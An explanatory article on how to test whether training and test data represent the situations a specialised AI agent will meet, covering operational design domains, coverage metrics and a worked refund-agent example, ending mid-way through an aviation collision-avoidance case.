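# Testing whether data represent the situations a specialised AI agent will face

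## What it means for data to represent an agent's work

A specialised AI agent is an AI system that acts, often through software tools or machinery, within one bounded kind of work. It might handle refunds for a shop, advise pilots on avoiding collisions or drive a car in one city. Its makers train it on one body of data and test it on another, and neither can contain every case the agent will meet in use. Representativeness is how well data stand for the situations the agent will face. A situation is one combination of the task, the user, the state of the agent's tools and surroundings, and what is at stake.

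A hypothetical online shop is building a refund agent. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and issues or refuses a refund. A customer asking to return an unworn jumper bought last week is one situation. The same request is a different situation if the payment system is down, or if a thief sends it from a stolen account.

### Four kinds of data

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes a training set as a collection of examples of the task. It notes that data determine how a learned component behaves, much as instructions do for ordinary software. For the refund agent, the examples might be old customer conversations, together with what the shop's clerks decided.

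Test data are cases that an agent's makers hold back from training, so they affect what the makers believe about the agent but not the agent itself. For an agent, each case is usually an episode, meaning one complete run on a task, with its inputs, actions and outcome. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a paper on the accuracy rules in the European Union's AI Act, states that a test set must be representative of the data the model will receive in use, since otherwise its scores do not indicate real performance.

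Reference data are what the agent looks up while it works, such as the returns policy and the order database. A well-trained agent with an outdated policy document will still refuse refunds it should grant. Operational data are logs of real use, including conversations, tool calls and sensor readings. Before launch, the shop has no operational data for its agent, only records of how human clerks did the job.

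Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance from the University of York, advise developers to keep the data for training and tuning apart from a verification set, which an independent team can use. This stops an agent from scoring well just because it has already seen the test cases. It does not protect against omissions that both sets share, and sets drawn from the same archive will usually share its omissions.

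### What a test score measures

What a tester wants to know is how well the agent will do on average in real use. Write p(s) for the share of real use that situation s makes up. These shares together are the deployment distribution. Write m(s) for the agent's performance in that situation, say the proportion of episodes it handles properly. Then, adding up over all situations:

Performance in use = Σ p(s) · m(s)

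A test set has its own shares, q(s). Apart from the chance variation of any finite test:

Test score = Σ q(s) · m(s)
Test score − performance in use = Σ [q(s) − p(s)] · m(s)

Suppose ordinary returns make up 80% of the shop's real requests, and the agent handles 98% of them properly. Orders paid partly by gift card make up 15%, and it handles 90% of those properly. Messages from stolen accounts make up the remaining 5%, and it handles 40% of those properly. Overall, the agent handles 93.9% of real requests properly, but it would score 97.6% on a test set with 95% ordinary returns, 5% gift-card orders and no stolen accounts.

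The missing situation matters more than those 3.7 points suggest. Because q(s) is zero for stolen accounts, the agent's performance on them doesn't affect the test score. If the agent paid every thief, performance in use would fall to 91.9%, but the score would still be 97.6%. The reason the cases are missing also makes this failure likely. Suppose the shop's clerks always dealt with stolen accounts by telephone, so the chat archive has none. An agent trained on that archive would have no examples of how to respond, and a test set from the same archive couldn't reveal the failure.

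Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) argue in *Representation in AI Evaluations* that poor representation may be a greater problem in test data than in training data, because it is hard to detect and can inflate the score. In one of their hypothetical examples, a developer builds a street-sign reader for the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom, but tests it only on American signs. Indonesian and Japanese signs follow the American standard, so it would be reasonable, but not certain, to guess that the reader works well on them. British signs follow a different standard, so the test gives no reason to expect success on them.

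The formula has two limits. It assumes that m(s) is the same in the test as in use, but this assumption fails if the tester describes situations too coarsely. For example, polite messages written by staff and angry ones from real customers may both count as "damaged item, within 30 days". The formula's average also gives every episode equal weight. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* gives the example of melanoma detection, where a model can reach high accuracy while missing the cancers because most moles are harmless. A perfect match between q and p would not fix this problem.

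### What "representative" has meant

Statisticians have never agreed that representative data are simply data in which q equals p, though the formula makes it look that way. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the dispute to 1895, when the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a sample could serve as an "approximate miniature" of a population. Some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman used "representative" to describe the sampling method instead of the sample itself, and both usages have continued since.

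The difference matters to anyone who fills a test set from logs. If a situation occurs once in every thousand conversations, a random draw of 500 conversations will miss it about 61% of the time (0.999 to the power 500), even though the method is representative in Neyman's sense.

William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed the uses of the phrase "representative sample" in four papers in 1979 and 1980. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list the six meanings from the early papers:

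- praise for the data, with no argument behind it;
- the absence of any force that selects some cases over others;
- a miniature, with the same proportions as the population;
- a typical or ideal case;
- coverage of the population's variety;
- a vague term that the writer makes precise later by describing the sampling method.

The course notes *Statistics and language* put the total across all four papers at nine.

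No dataset can match an agent's work in every respect. Chasalow and Levy point out that nobody can check every variable, and that combinations of variables would have to match too. For example, a test set can contain the right shares of damaged goods and foreign orders but no damaged foreign orders. A claim that data are representative therefore needs to list the properties on which they match the work.

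Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduce the older meanings of "representative" to three measurable concepts, two of which matter most for AI systems. Reflection means that the data match the population's proportions. Coverage means that the data include the population's variety, whatever the proportions. They also reviewed 108 dataset papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a large machine-learning meeting. Of these, 61% used the notion of coverage and 14% the notion of a miniature of the population (a paper could use several notions). Ten simply asserted that their data were representative.

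### Mirroring against covering: the census experiments

To compare the two aims, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used 2018 US census survey data on 195,665 working Californians. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of a person's income from nine features, including age, education, race and hours worked. In each of five rounds, they set aside a fifth of the people for testing and trained one model on all the rest. They then trained further models on samples a fifth the size of that training pool, about 31,000 people each.

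The miniature sample kept the pool's proportions of age, sex and race. Two other samples were chosen for coverage. One used density sampling, which gave people with unusual combinations of features a higher chance of selection. The other used a determinantal point process, a probability rule that favours sets whose members differ from one another. The results include the average error and two gaps between White people (62.2% of the data) and Native Americans (0.9%): one in the predictions overall, and one that takes true income into account. Lower values are better in every column.

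| Training data | Mean squared error | Gap in predictions | Gap given true income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training pool | 0.7912 | 0.2286 | 0.0016 |
| Miniature | 0.7915 | 0.2401 | 0.0017 |
| Density sample | 0.8321 | 0.1637 | 0.0010 |
| Determinantal sample | 0.7989 | 0.2144 | 0.0015 |

The miniature matched the full pool almost exactly with a fifth of the data. Compared with the miniature, density sampling raised average error by about 5% and cut the gap in predictions by about a third. This result depends partly on how performance was measured. The test set contained Californians in their natural proportions, so the average error gave most weight to the groups that also made up most of the miniature. The gap in predictions measures fairness, and it can shrink without the model becoming more accurate for the smaller group.

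Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also applied the California models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, which is the more informative test for anyone who expects conditions to change. The density-trained model had the lower error in 41 of those 50 places, with an average improvement of 4%. When they trained on Massachusetts instead, the miniature again did better in that state but worse elsewhere.

These are linear models with nine inputs, so we can't assume the percentages hold for a refund agent. It is plausible more widely, though, that training data mirroring one population favour its majority, and that broad coverage gives some protection when the population shifts. That protection depends on how the data are sampled. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard warn that methods that sample for coverage find rare groups only where those groups look different in the data, and they cite work in which sampling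 for diverse images failed to improve the balance of men and women. A thief's message may read exactly like an honest customer's, and sampling for unusual wording would then miss it.

For training data, mirroring is the natural aim when future use will resemble the past and the average result matters most. Coverage is the better aim when conditions may shift or when failure in a rare situation would be serious. For test data, the choice depends on what the tester wants to find out. Estimating next month's error rate requires data in the proportions of real use, while finding situations in which the agent fails requires enough cases of each situation. Bergman and colleagues give the example of a detector of hate speech in Portuguese. A random sample of online text would be overwhelmingly Brazilian, and the share of speakers who live in Angola or Mozambique does not determine how much text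 is needed from those countries.

One test set can serve both purposes if the tester knows the deployment distribution, p(s). The tester collects enough episodes in every situation, measures m(s) separately for each, and weights the results by p(s). Without a trustworthy p(s), the separate results are still valid, but the tester can't reliably combine them into one figure for performance in deployment.

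### Why an agent needs more than a classifier does

Most of this thinking was developed for surveys and for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. When a melanoma detector labels a photograph, the label doesn't affect which patient's photograph comes next. But an agent's actions affect what it meets next. If the refund agent asks for a photo of the damage, the next input is a photo or an annoyed refusal to send one. If it issues the refund first and checks afterwards, it may have to deal with an order the shop has refunded twice.

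A situation for an agent is therefore often a sequence, and its probability has two sources:

Probability of an episode = probability of the opening × the product, over all steps, of (probability that the agent takes this action, given what has happened so far) × (probability that the surroundings respond this way)

The formula includes the agent's own behaviour, so the agent partly determines its deployment distribution, and a new version of the agent can change that distribution even if the customers stay the same. Records of human clerks contain the states that clerks got into. They may have very few examples of the problems an agent creates for itself, such as a third attempt at a payment that had already gone through.

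Delseny and colleagues make a related distinction between passive data collection, which is independent of the system's decisions during learning, and active collection, which depends on them. They class reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, as active. Their white paper covers only passive learning from a fixed, labelled dataset, as a reasonable first step towards certification. Much of the work on representative data has the same limits, and it applies only partly to agents.

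An agent's situation also includes its tools and permissions. "Please refund my order" is a low-stakes message for an agent that may only draft a reply, but a higher-stakes one for an agent that can pay out £500 by itself. A tool may succeed, time out, reject the request or return old data. If each of six steps can have any of these four results, one opening message can lead to 4,096 sequences of tool results. Most will be rare, and some will differ in ways that don't matter, but a test set that varies only the customer's wording covers just one of them.

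### The same ideas under other names

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that appear in the data at least once, or at least a set number of times. Proportional match is how closely the frequencies of situations in the data agree with their frequencies in deployment. Engineers and researchers in different fields use other terms for these ideas, and sometimes use the same term for different things.

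Aviation is the most confusing case. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, work with European Union Aviation Safety Agency guidance that refers to the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system's makers intend it to work. The paper uses "coverage" for the whole and "representativeness" for one of its parts.

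Researchers on automated driving also use the narrow sense. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) measures how far a set of driving scenarios departs from the distribution of operating conditions. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) distinguishes coverage from realism, meaning whether test examples resemble what real users would ask. The York guidance lists four desirable properties, of which only "complete" corresponds to the two terms above.

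| Word | Where | Meaning there | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Stefani and colleagues | Data span the combinations of conditions in the ODD | Coverage |
| Representativeness | Stefani and colleagues | Data follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes | Proportional match |
| Coverage | Stefani and colleagues | Both of these together | Representativeness |
| Coverage | *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* | Share of groups of factors with at least k examples | Coverage |
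| Reflection | Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard | Sample mirrors the population | Proportional match |
| Relevant | Ashmore and colleagues | Data belong to the intended domain: German road signs do not suit a system for British roads | None; a precondition for both |
| Complete | Ashmore and colleagues | Suitable distributions and combinations of features are present | Coverage and proportional match |
| Balanced | Ashmore and colleagues | Features and classes are suitably spread within the dataset itself | None |
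| Accurate | Ashmore and colleagues | Measurements and labels are correct | None |

Balance is the property people most easily mistake for representativeness. If the shop grants nine refund requests in ten, for example, a test set with equal numbers of granted and refused requests is balanced but does not match the shop's actual proportions. It may also lack whole kinds of situations among both the granted and the refused requests.

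In writing on fairness, "representativeness" typically refers to whether a dataset can support an accurate model for its target population, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Whether a dataset meets this definition depends on the outcome of training, so counting cases in the data isn't enough to tell.

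## Describing the situations the agent will face

Measuring how well data cover an agent's situations requires a list of those situations. The list comes from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the agent's makers intend it to work.

Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, trace the term "operational design domain" (ODD) to the car industry, where the engineering body SAE used it to define levels of driving automation. A driving ODD covers conditions such as weather, location, time of day and traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later adapted the idea to AI components inside larger systems. A more recent car standard, ISO 34503, separates the ODD from the target operational domain, meaning the conditions the system may meet in the real world. Designers cannot specify those conditions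 completely, so they have to match the ODD to them as closely as they can and make sure that the system does not operate outside the ODD.

When a conversation falls outside the ODD, the refund agent passes the customer to a clerk. The ODD therefore separates the conversations the agent has to handle well from those it only has to recognise and hand over.

### Writing it down before counting data

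*Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) recommends defining the operational design domain (ODD) and its variables, and specifying the dataset before collecting it. It illustrates the danger of bias with a set of pet photographs in which all the cats are indoors with a food bowl and all the dogs are outdoors against greenery. A team that started from these photographs could easily overlook the background as a variable, because it never varies for either animal.

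Several sources can supply the ODD's content. The first is task analysis, in which someone sits with the shop's clerks and notes what they check before they pay. This gives the types of request and the states an order can be in. Hazard analysis works backwards from harm. For example, the shop could refund an order twice if a payment times out after going through and the agent tries again, so the ODD needs a dimension for the state of the payment tool. Incident records add failures that nobody thought of. Operators know about conditions that never reached the archive, such as the stolen accounts that clerks dealt with by telephone. Logs are useful for checking the resulting list, but they contain only the cases that the old process let in.

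Cappi, Cohen and colleagues want subject-matter experts to define the operating environment before data scientists start work. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026), a method for designing language-model agents, also brings subject experts and developers together. At the shop, clerks and the payments and fraud teams would write the ODD, and developers would add what the agent can and can't observe. Someone who did not build the agent should review the result, since its builders have an interest in defining a domain that suits it.

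The runway example in Cappi and colleagues shows why the experts and developers have to keep talking. The experts described a landing approach with six ranges, including a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point and a roll of up to 10 degrees either way. The developers then realised that their detector would struggle to pick the right runway from two parallel ones. They narrowed the ODD to approaches with only one candidate runway, and they insist that such a restriction must be reported to the designers of the whole aircraft system, who might otherwise still count on the detector at airports with parallel runways.

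Each dimension needs a name that people understand and a definite set of values, either a numerical range or a fixed list. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes the next step, turning these dimensions into attributes that a team can record for every item in a dataset. Rabe, in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (2026), sets out the whole sequence in five steps: describing the situations in plain language, breaking the description into dimensions, listing the scenarios formally, checking the existing dataset, and adapting it. The first three steps need no data. Rabe's proposal is a doctoral research plan, and its trials on public driving datasets have not yet been done.

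The invented refund agent will have four dimensions:

| Dimension | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Request | Late delivery, change of mind, price complaint, damaged item, disputed charge |
| Order state | In transit, delivered, partly refunded |
| Tool state | Working, timing out |
| Customer conduct | Ordinary, pressing |

A pressing customer repeats the demand, claims urgency or threatens a bad review. The four dimensions give 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 combinations. Four of these include "damaged item, in transit", which is impossible because the customer hasn't yet seen the item, so 56 remain.

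Rabe uses constraints of this kind to remove driving scenarios that make no sense, such as a car crossing a motorway. A team should record these constraints separately from the situations it chooses to exclude. Even if the shop decides that the agent won't serve business customers, those customers will still write to it, so the test set needs some of their messages to check that the agent hands them over.

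### Expert definition: the flight envelope

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the most careful account of how experts can define an ODD. In its method, experts start with the conditions in which the whole product must work, and assign a portion of these to each component. The parameters fall into three groups: environmental parameters outside the system, such as air temperature; operational parameters within it, such as speed; and system health parameters, which specify whether the system must cope with worn or failed parts. Software teams may overlook system health, which includes the refund agent's tool state.

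Their example is a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft should work, with speed given as a Mach number (the ratio of airspeed to the local speed of sound). A component used during take-off must work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. But heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or the limit is a mistake that will come to light in service and should be about Mach 0.5. There are also too few take-off data from below sea level, so the designers restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above. The component's limit stays at −1,300 feet, which leaves an explicit gap between −1,300 feet and zero that something other than the model must handle.

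Kaakai and colleagues then classify data by their relation to the ODD. The examples here concern the learned model:

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | A corner of the ODD that can occur | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner that can't occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
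| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Inside only because of a data error | 20,000 ft entered as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside on the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Two of these categories can reveal a missing dimension. Some apparent outliers would be nominal if the ODD had one more parameter. Suppose the shop's logs contain a damage complaint about a parcel that the tracking system still lists as in transit. If the parcel has arrived, the complaint is genuine and the ODD lacks a dimension for tracking accuracy. Deleting the record as impossible would remove evidence of that gap.

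Novelty is more dangerous. In the flight example, the ODD leaves out air temperature. Warmer air changes the Mach number for a given airspeed, so the model gives the wrong response to a reading that looks normal. The refund agent faces the same problem when a thief uses a stolen account to send a polite change-of-mind request about a delivered order. The request has permitted values on all four dimensions, so the agent treats the thief as a genuine customer. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring in operation may not detect such data, because if designers could detect the relevant feature, they would already have made it a parameter. Sometimes only the effects are visible, such as an output outside its normal range.

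When experts define the situations, they can include ones that nobody has recorded and document a reason for each limit, but they can miss situations they don't think of. Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that support for their approach rests largely on agreement within an industry committee, and that aviation standards had no rigorous process for developing and validating such a domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly criticises EASA's guidance for setting objectives without prescribing tools or methods. EASA (2026) has since consulted on a third issue of that guidance, which extends it to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

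### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts also find it hard to describe how conditions interact, especially where weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore construct the ODD from records of past operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the conditions at the time, such as distance and speed. The method has six steps:

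1. Separate the records that belong in the domain from any that definitely do not, and set aside some of the first group for calibration.
2. Merge records that differ by less than the recording equipment can distinguish, so that repeated visits to one condition do not distort the domain's shape.
3. Centre a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) on each remaining record. It equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The spacing between neighbouring records determines its width.
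4. Combine the functions into one score for any condition x: α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). The score is close to 1 if x is near any record, or fairly near several.
5. Check the score at every record known to lie outside the domain. Where it is too high, narrow the function that contributes most, and repeat until all these scores are below a chosen limit.
6. Use the calibration records to choose a threshold, so that no more than a set share of future records of the same kind will fall below it. A condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches the threshold.

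Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain was already known. The vertical version had 622,110 recorded states and the horizontal one 385,925. For each, they scored a million test points, some inside the true domain and some outside. Precision, the share of accepted points that were inside the true domain, stayed above 0.99. Accepting every point would have given a precision of 0.789 for the vertical system and 0.738 for the horizontal one. Recall, the share of points inside the true domain that the method accepted, was much lower. With the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of future records, it was 0.592 for the vertical system and 0.461 for the horizontal one.

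The derived domain therefore left out 41% and 54% of the test points that belonged in it, despite the 10% limit. These results don't violate the limit, because it applies to future records from the same source, and the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the true domain. A shop using this kind of guarantee would learn how well the domain fits its archive, but nothing about customers missing from the archive.

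In another test, the researchers removed from the vertical data a dangerous region in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in height and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. They then checked how often different methods wrongly put points from that region inside the domain. The convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records, wrongly included 54.7% of the points. The new method included 4.2%, and only 0.55% once the researchers supplied records from the region as known exclusions. The method can exclude a hole in the data far better than a simple boundary can, though someone still has to know that the hole is dangerous.

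Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main limitation is that the ODD includes any unsafe conditions found in the records and omits valid conditions missing from them. They present the method as a support for expert work, and they have not tested it on mislabelled records or on conditions that change between development and use.

If a team defines the domain from the data at hand and then measures how well the same data cover it, it will overestimate the coverage. A domain derived from the shop's chat archive would leave out stolen accounts, just as the archive does. The method also relies on measurable distances between conditions, which exist for altitude and speed, but there is no obvious distance between a price complaint and a disputed charge. For the refund agent, logs are more useful for checking the experts' list. A request that fits none of the listed values suggests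 that one is missing. If no requests match a value, the team needs to get data for it from elsewhere.

### Adding probabilities to the description

Estimating an agent's performance in use requires knowing how often different situations occur, which neither a list of allowed values nor a boundary around past records shows. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) adds these frequencies to an ontology, a structured description of the things in a domain, their properties and their relations. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, and Wiesbrock assigns each class a probability.

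Wiesbrock's example is an automatic train that must detect obstacles. The ontology describes a track as a series of segments, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and then adds signals, roads, weather and people. Because there are too many combinations to give each one a probability, the modeller specifies how often each value occurs on its own and describes the important dependencies separately. For example, high-speed lines have no tight bends, and fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. Algorithms then complete the model as a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities at each point depend on the values at the points leading to it.

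The dependencies can matter a great deal. Suppose the refund agent's payment tool times out in 2% of episodes and customers press the agent to hurry in 10% (all these figures are invented). If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.2% of episodes. But people waiting for a stalled refund tend to get impatient. If 40% of customers press the agent when the tool times out, the two coincide in 0.8% of episodes, four times as often. The agent is also most likely to attempt a second payment when both happen together.

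Wiesbrock also proposes that the modeller keep splitting classes until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. A difference in failure rate within a class is therefore a practical sign of a missing dimension. If the refund agent properly handles 99% of damage claims with a photograph but only 70% of those without one (again invented figures), the presence of a photograph should be a dimension. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can apply this rule systematically with realistic resources. The rule also requires test results, which statistical searches can then examine for differences that nobody has listed.

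The same report gives a hypothetical example of how an average can hide a problem when a dimension is missing. A train may fail to detect a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the requirement, even though the system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. A test can reveal this difference only if it treats skin colour as a dimension.

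The strongest argument for the approach is that it makes assumptions about frequency explicit. The customer and developer can discuss them, an auditor can compare them with statistics, and the model can serve as a requirements document. Wiesbrock also cites earlier experiments in which even rough probabilities gave better results than choosing combinations without regard to frequency. But before launch, the shop can base its probabilities only on guesses and its clerks' records, which don't reflect the agent's effect on how customers behave.

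The three approaches therefore work best together. Experts should decide what belongs in the ODD, because only they can include situations that have never been recorded or exclude ones that are common but unsafe. Logs can then reveal situations the experts missed, and probabilities can be added where there is evidence for them.

### Dimensions for language-model agents

Flight and rail engineers can begin describing an ODD with physical quantities. Few of these apply to a language-model agent, but its makers can limit its surroundings by design. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent that can use only reservation tools, such as ticket lookup and refunds, and cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. Each tool the makers withhold removes a set of situations from the ODD.

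*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) divides what remains into the knowledge and rules that guide the agent, the tools and systems on which it acts, and the arrangements for verifying and approving its actions. Each part suggests dimensions. For tools, *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* asks designers to specify how the agent handles ambiguity, retries, errors and partial results, which is a longer list than "working" and "timing out". A fuller description of the refund agent might look like this:

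| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Request | One of the five types, several at once, or unclear |
| User | Ordinary or pressing; account holder or someone else |
| Tool state | Working, timing out, returning partial or outdated data |
| Permissions | May pay, may pay with approval, may only draft a reply |
| Length of task | One exchange, many exchanges, resumed after a break |
| Hostile input | None, a false claim, instructions hidden in an attachment |
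| Severity of a mistake | Small and reversible, large, irreversible |

The ODD should specify what the agent is permitted to do, as well as what it is able to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) defines the domain by both legitimacy and feasibility. It gives the example of a robot that could navigate a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy bars it from the corridor at certain hours. In that framework, safety guarantees that depend on the ODD no longer hold once the robot leaves it, however capable the robot is.

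Hostile input is hard to describe with probabilities because attackers respond to an agent's weaknesses, whereas weather does not respond to a train's. A thief who finds wording that works will use it again, so past frequency is a poor guide, and a hostile situation may belong in the ODD even if the logs contain no example.

Severity is easy to leave out because it describes the result of a mistake, while the other dimensions describe what the agent encounters. The four-dimension version of the refund agent omits it, so a £5 mug and a £500 television, both delivered damaged, fall into the same combination if the customers and tools behave alike. A test set could consist almost entirely of mugs and still appear to cover that combination. Order value can substitute for severity here if the team also marks mistakes it can't reverse, such as sending money to a closed account.

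Adding four more dimensions with three values each would expand the table from 60 combinations to 4,860. A dimension is worth keeping if changing its value could change the correct action, the agent's chance of failure or the resulting harm. The shop can reasonably begin with four dimensions, as long as it records what it left out and why.

### When human categories differ from the model's

Even a thorough ODD describes the world in human categories. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that this makes it an unreliable basis for testing. A learned model receives arrays of numbers, and the differences that affect its output need not correspond to anything a person would list. For example, they show a picture of street art on a building that an image model identified as a bus. Fog and rain are hard for human drivers but may not be the hardest conditions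 for a model. They say that refining the human description or collecting more data would close some gaps but could also create false confidence.

The refund agent could have the same problem. Its test set might contain plenty of episodes in all 56 combinations, and the agent might still wrongly refuse requests written without capital letters. Writing style isn't one of the dimensions because no clerk would treat such a message differently.

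Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description to design the system, then probing the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Safety engineers could use the differences between the two to decide where to add safeguards or more training. Ryan and McDermid present the idea in a short position statement without experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible it is. They also note that engineers would have to translate the model's internal distinctions back into terms useful for safety analysis.

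That need for translation is the best reply to the more radical reading of their argument. Somebody has to take responsibility for where the agent may work. A shop manager can approve a rule that disputed charges over £500 go to a clerk, but can't meaningfully approve a region in a model's internal representation. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues require parameters that a human can understand, but they also move closer to what the model receives by translating weather into the brightness and contrast of an image. Similarly, if probing shows that missing capitals affect refunds, the shop's team can add writing style to the ODD, and both the manager and the testers will know what it means.

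## Building the representativeness matrix and measuring coverage

Once a team has listed the conditions in the ODD, it can build a table with a cell for each combination of them. Each cell records how much data the team has for that combination and how much it needs. "Representativeness matrix" is a working name for this table and does not refer to a standardised method. Engineers in aviation, driving and software testing use many tables of this kind. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, ISO 8800 defines representativeness as a match between the distribution of the data and the environment they describe, free of biases.

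The matrix is only the start of an assessment. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium's report on a two-year project for EASA, drew on more than 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that affect how complete and representative a dataset is. The consortium tried a range of methods on flight data, images and speech. None could isolate even a few of those factors, and all needed careful expert interpretation. The consortium recommends first using the ODD to specify the data before collection, which is the stage the matrix belongs to, and then using the trained model's behaviour to correct the dataset.

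### The procedure

1. Cross the dimensions, making a cell for every combination of values.
2. Remove the impossible cells and record a reason for each. Impossible cells lower the coverage figure unfairly, but removing cells that are merely rare raises it unfairly.
3. Set the bin widths. The team cuts each numerical dimension into ranges, or bins, and makes them narrow where a small change could alter the correct action or the harm. If refunds over £500 need a clerk's approval, one bin should end at exactly £500.
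4. Tag every episode with a value on each dimension. Logs record whether a tool timed out, but someone has to judge whether a customer was pressing. Two people should tag the same sample and compare their answers.
5. Count the episodes in each cell.
6. List the cells that are empty or below the required minimum.

The coverage figure follows directly:

Coverage at minimum k = possible cells with at least k episodes ÷ all possible cells

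The refund agent's four dimensions give 60 combinations, of which 56 are possible. Suppose the shop takes 2,000 test episodes from its chat archive. The table below adds the three order states together to save space, and its numbers are invented.

| Request | Tool working, customer ordinary | Tool working, customer pressing | Tool timing out, customer ordinary | Tool timing out, customer pressing |
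|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 520 | 70 | 12 | 0 |
| Change of mind | 610 | 30 | 11 | 0 |
| Price complaint | 190 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Damaged item | 300 | 40 | 7 | 0 |
| Disputed charge | 140 | 35 | 5 | 0 |

The last column is empty. Perhaps the clerks called impatient customers back whenever the payment system stalled, so those conversations never reached the archive. The column represents 14 cells, and if every other cell has at least one episode, the data cover 42 of the 56 cells, or 75%.

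Someone who checked the dimensions one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The test set has 40 episodes with a timing-out tool and 200 with a pressing customer, and it contains all five request types and all three order states. The gap appears only when the team looks at combinations:

| What the team checks | Found in the data | Possible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 12 | 12 | 100% |
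| Pairs of values | 49 | 50 | 98% |
| Triples of values | 80 | 88 | 91% |
| Full cells | 42 | 56 | 75% |

Every shortfall in this table comes from one missing pair. Pair coverage is 98%, but the missing pair appears in a quarter of the cells and is where the agent is most likely to pay a customer twice. A team should therefore report the missing combinations along with the percentage.

### The VerticalCAS case

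Under EASA's guidance, test data should cover the whole ODD. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a five-step procedure for demonstrating this coverage. Engineers first merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain or snow, after checking that merging them hides no safety-relevant differences. They then work out which parameters depend on one another.

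In the third step they remove combinations. Where physics fixes a relationship, they can do this exactly. Where the relationship is only statistical, they may drop very unlikely combinations if the certification authority agrees. Next they divide the remaining space into bins, with finer bins where a parameter matters more to safety. Finally, they compare the bins with the scenarios they have already run:

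r_cov = |B_reduced,covered| / |B_reduced|

B_reduced is the set of bin combinations that remain after the removals. The numerator is the number of these combinations that contain at least one data point from a test scenario. The method treats coverage as sufficient only when r_cov equals 1. If r_cov is lower, engineers turn the missing combinations into new scenarios, run them and measure coverage again.

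Stefani and colleagues tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots how to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Five variables describe an encounter:

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
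| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

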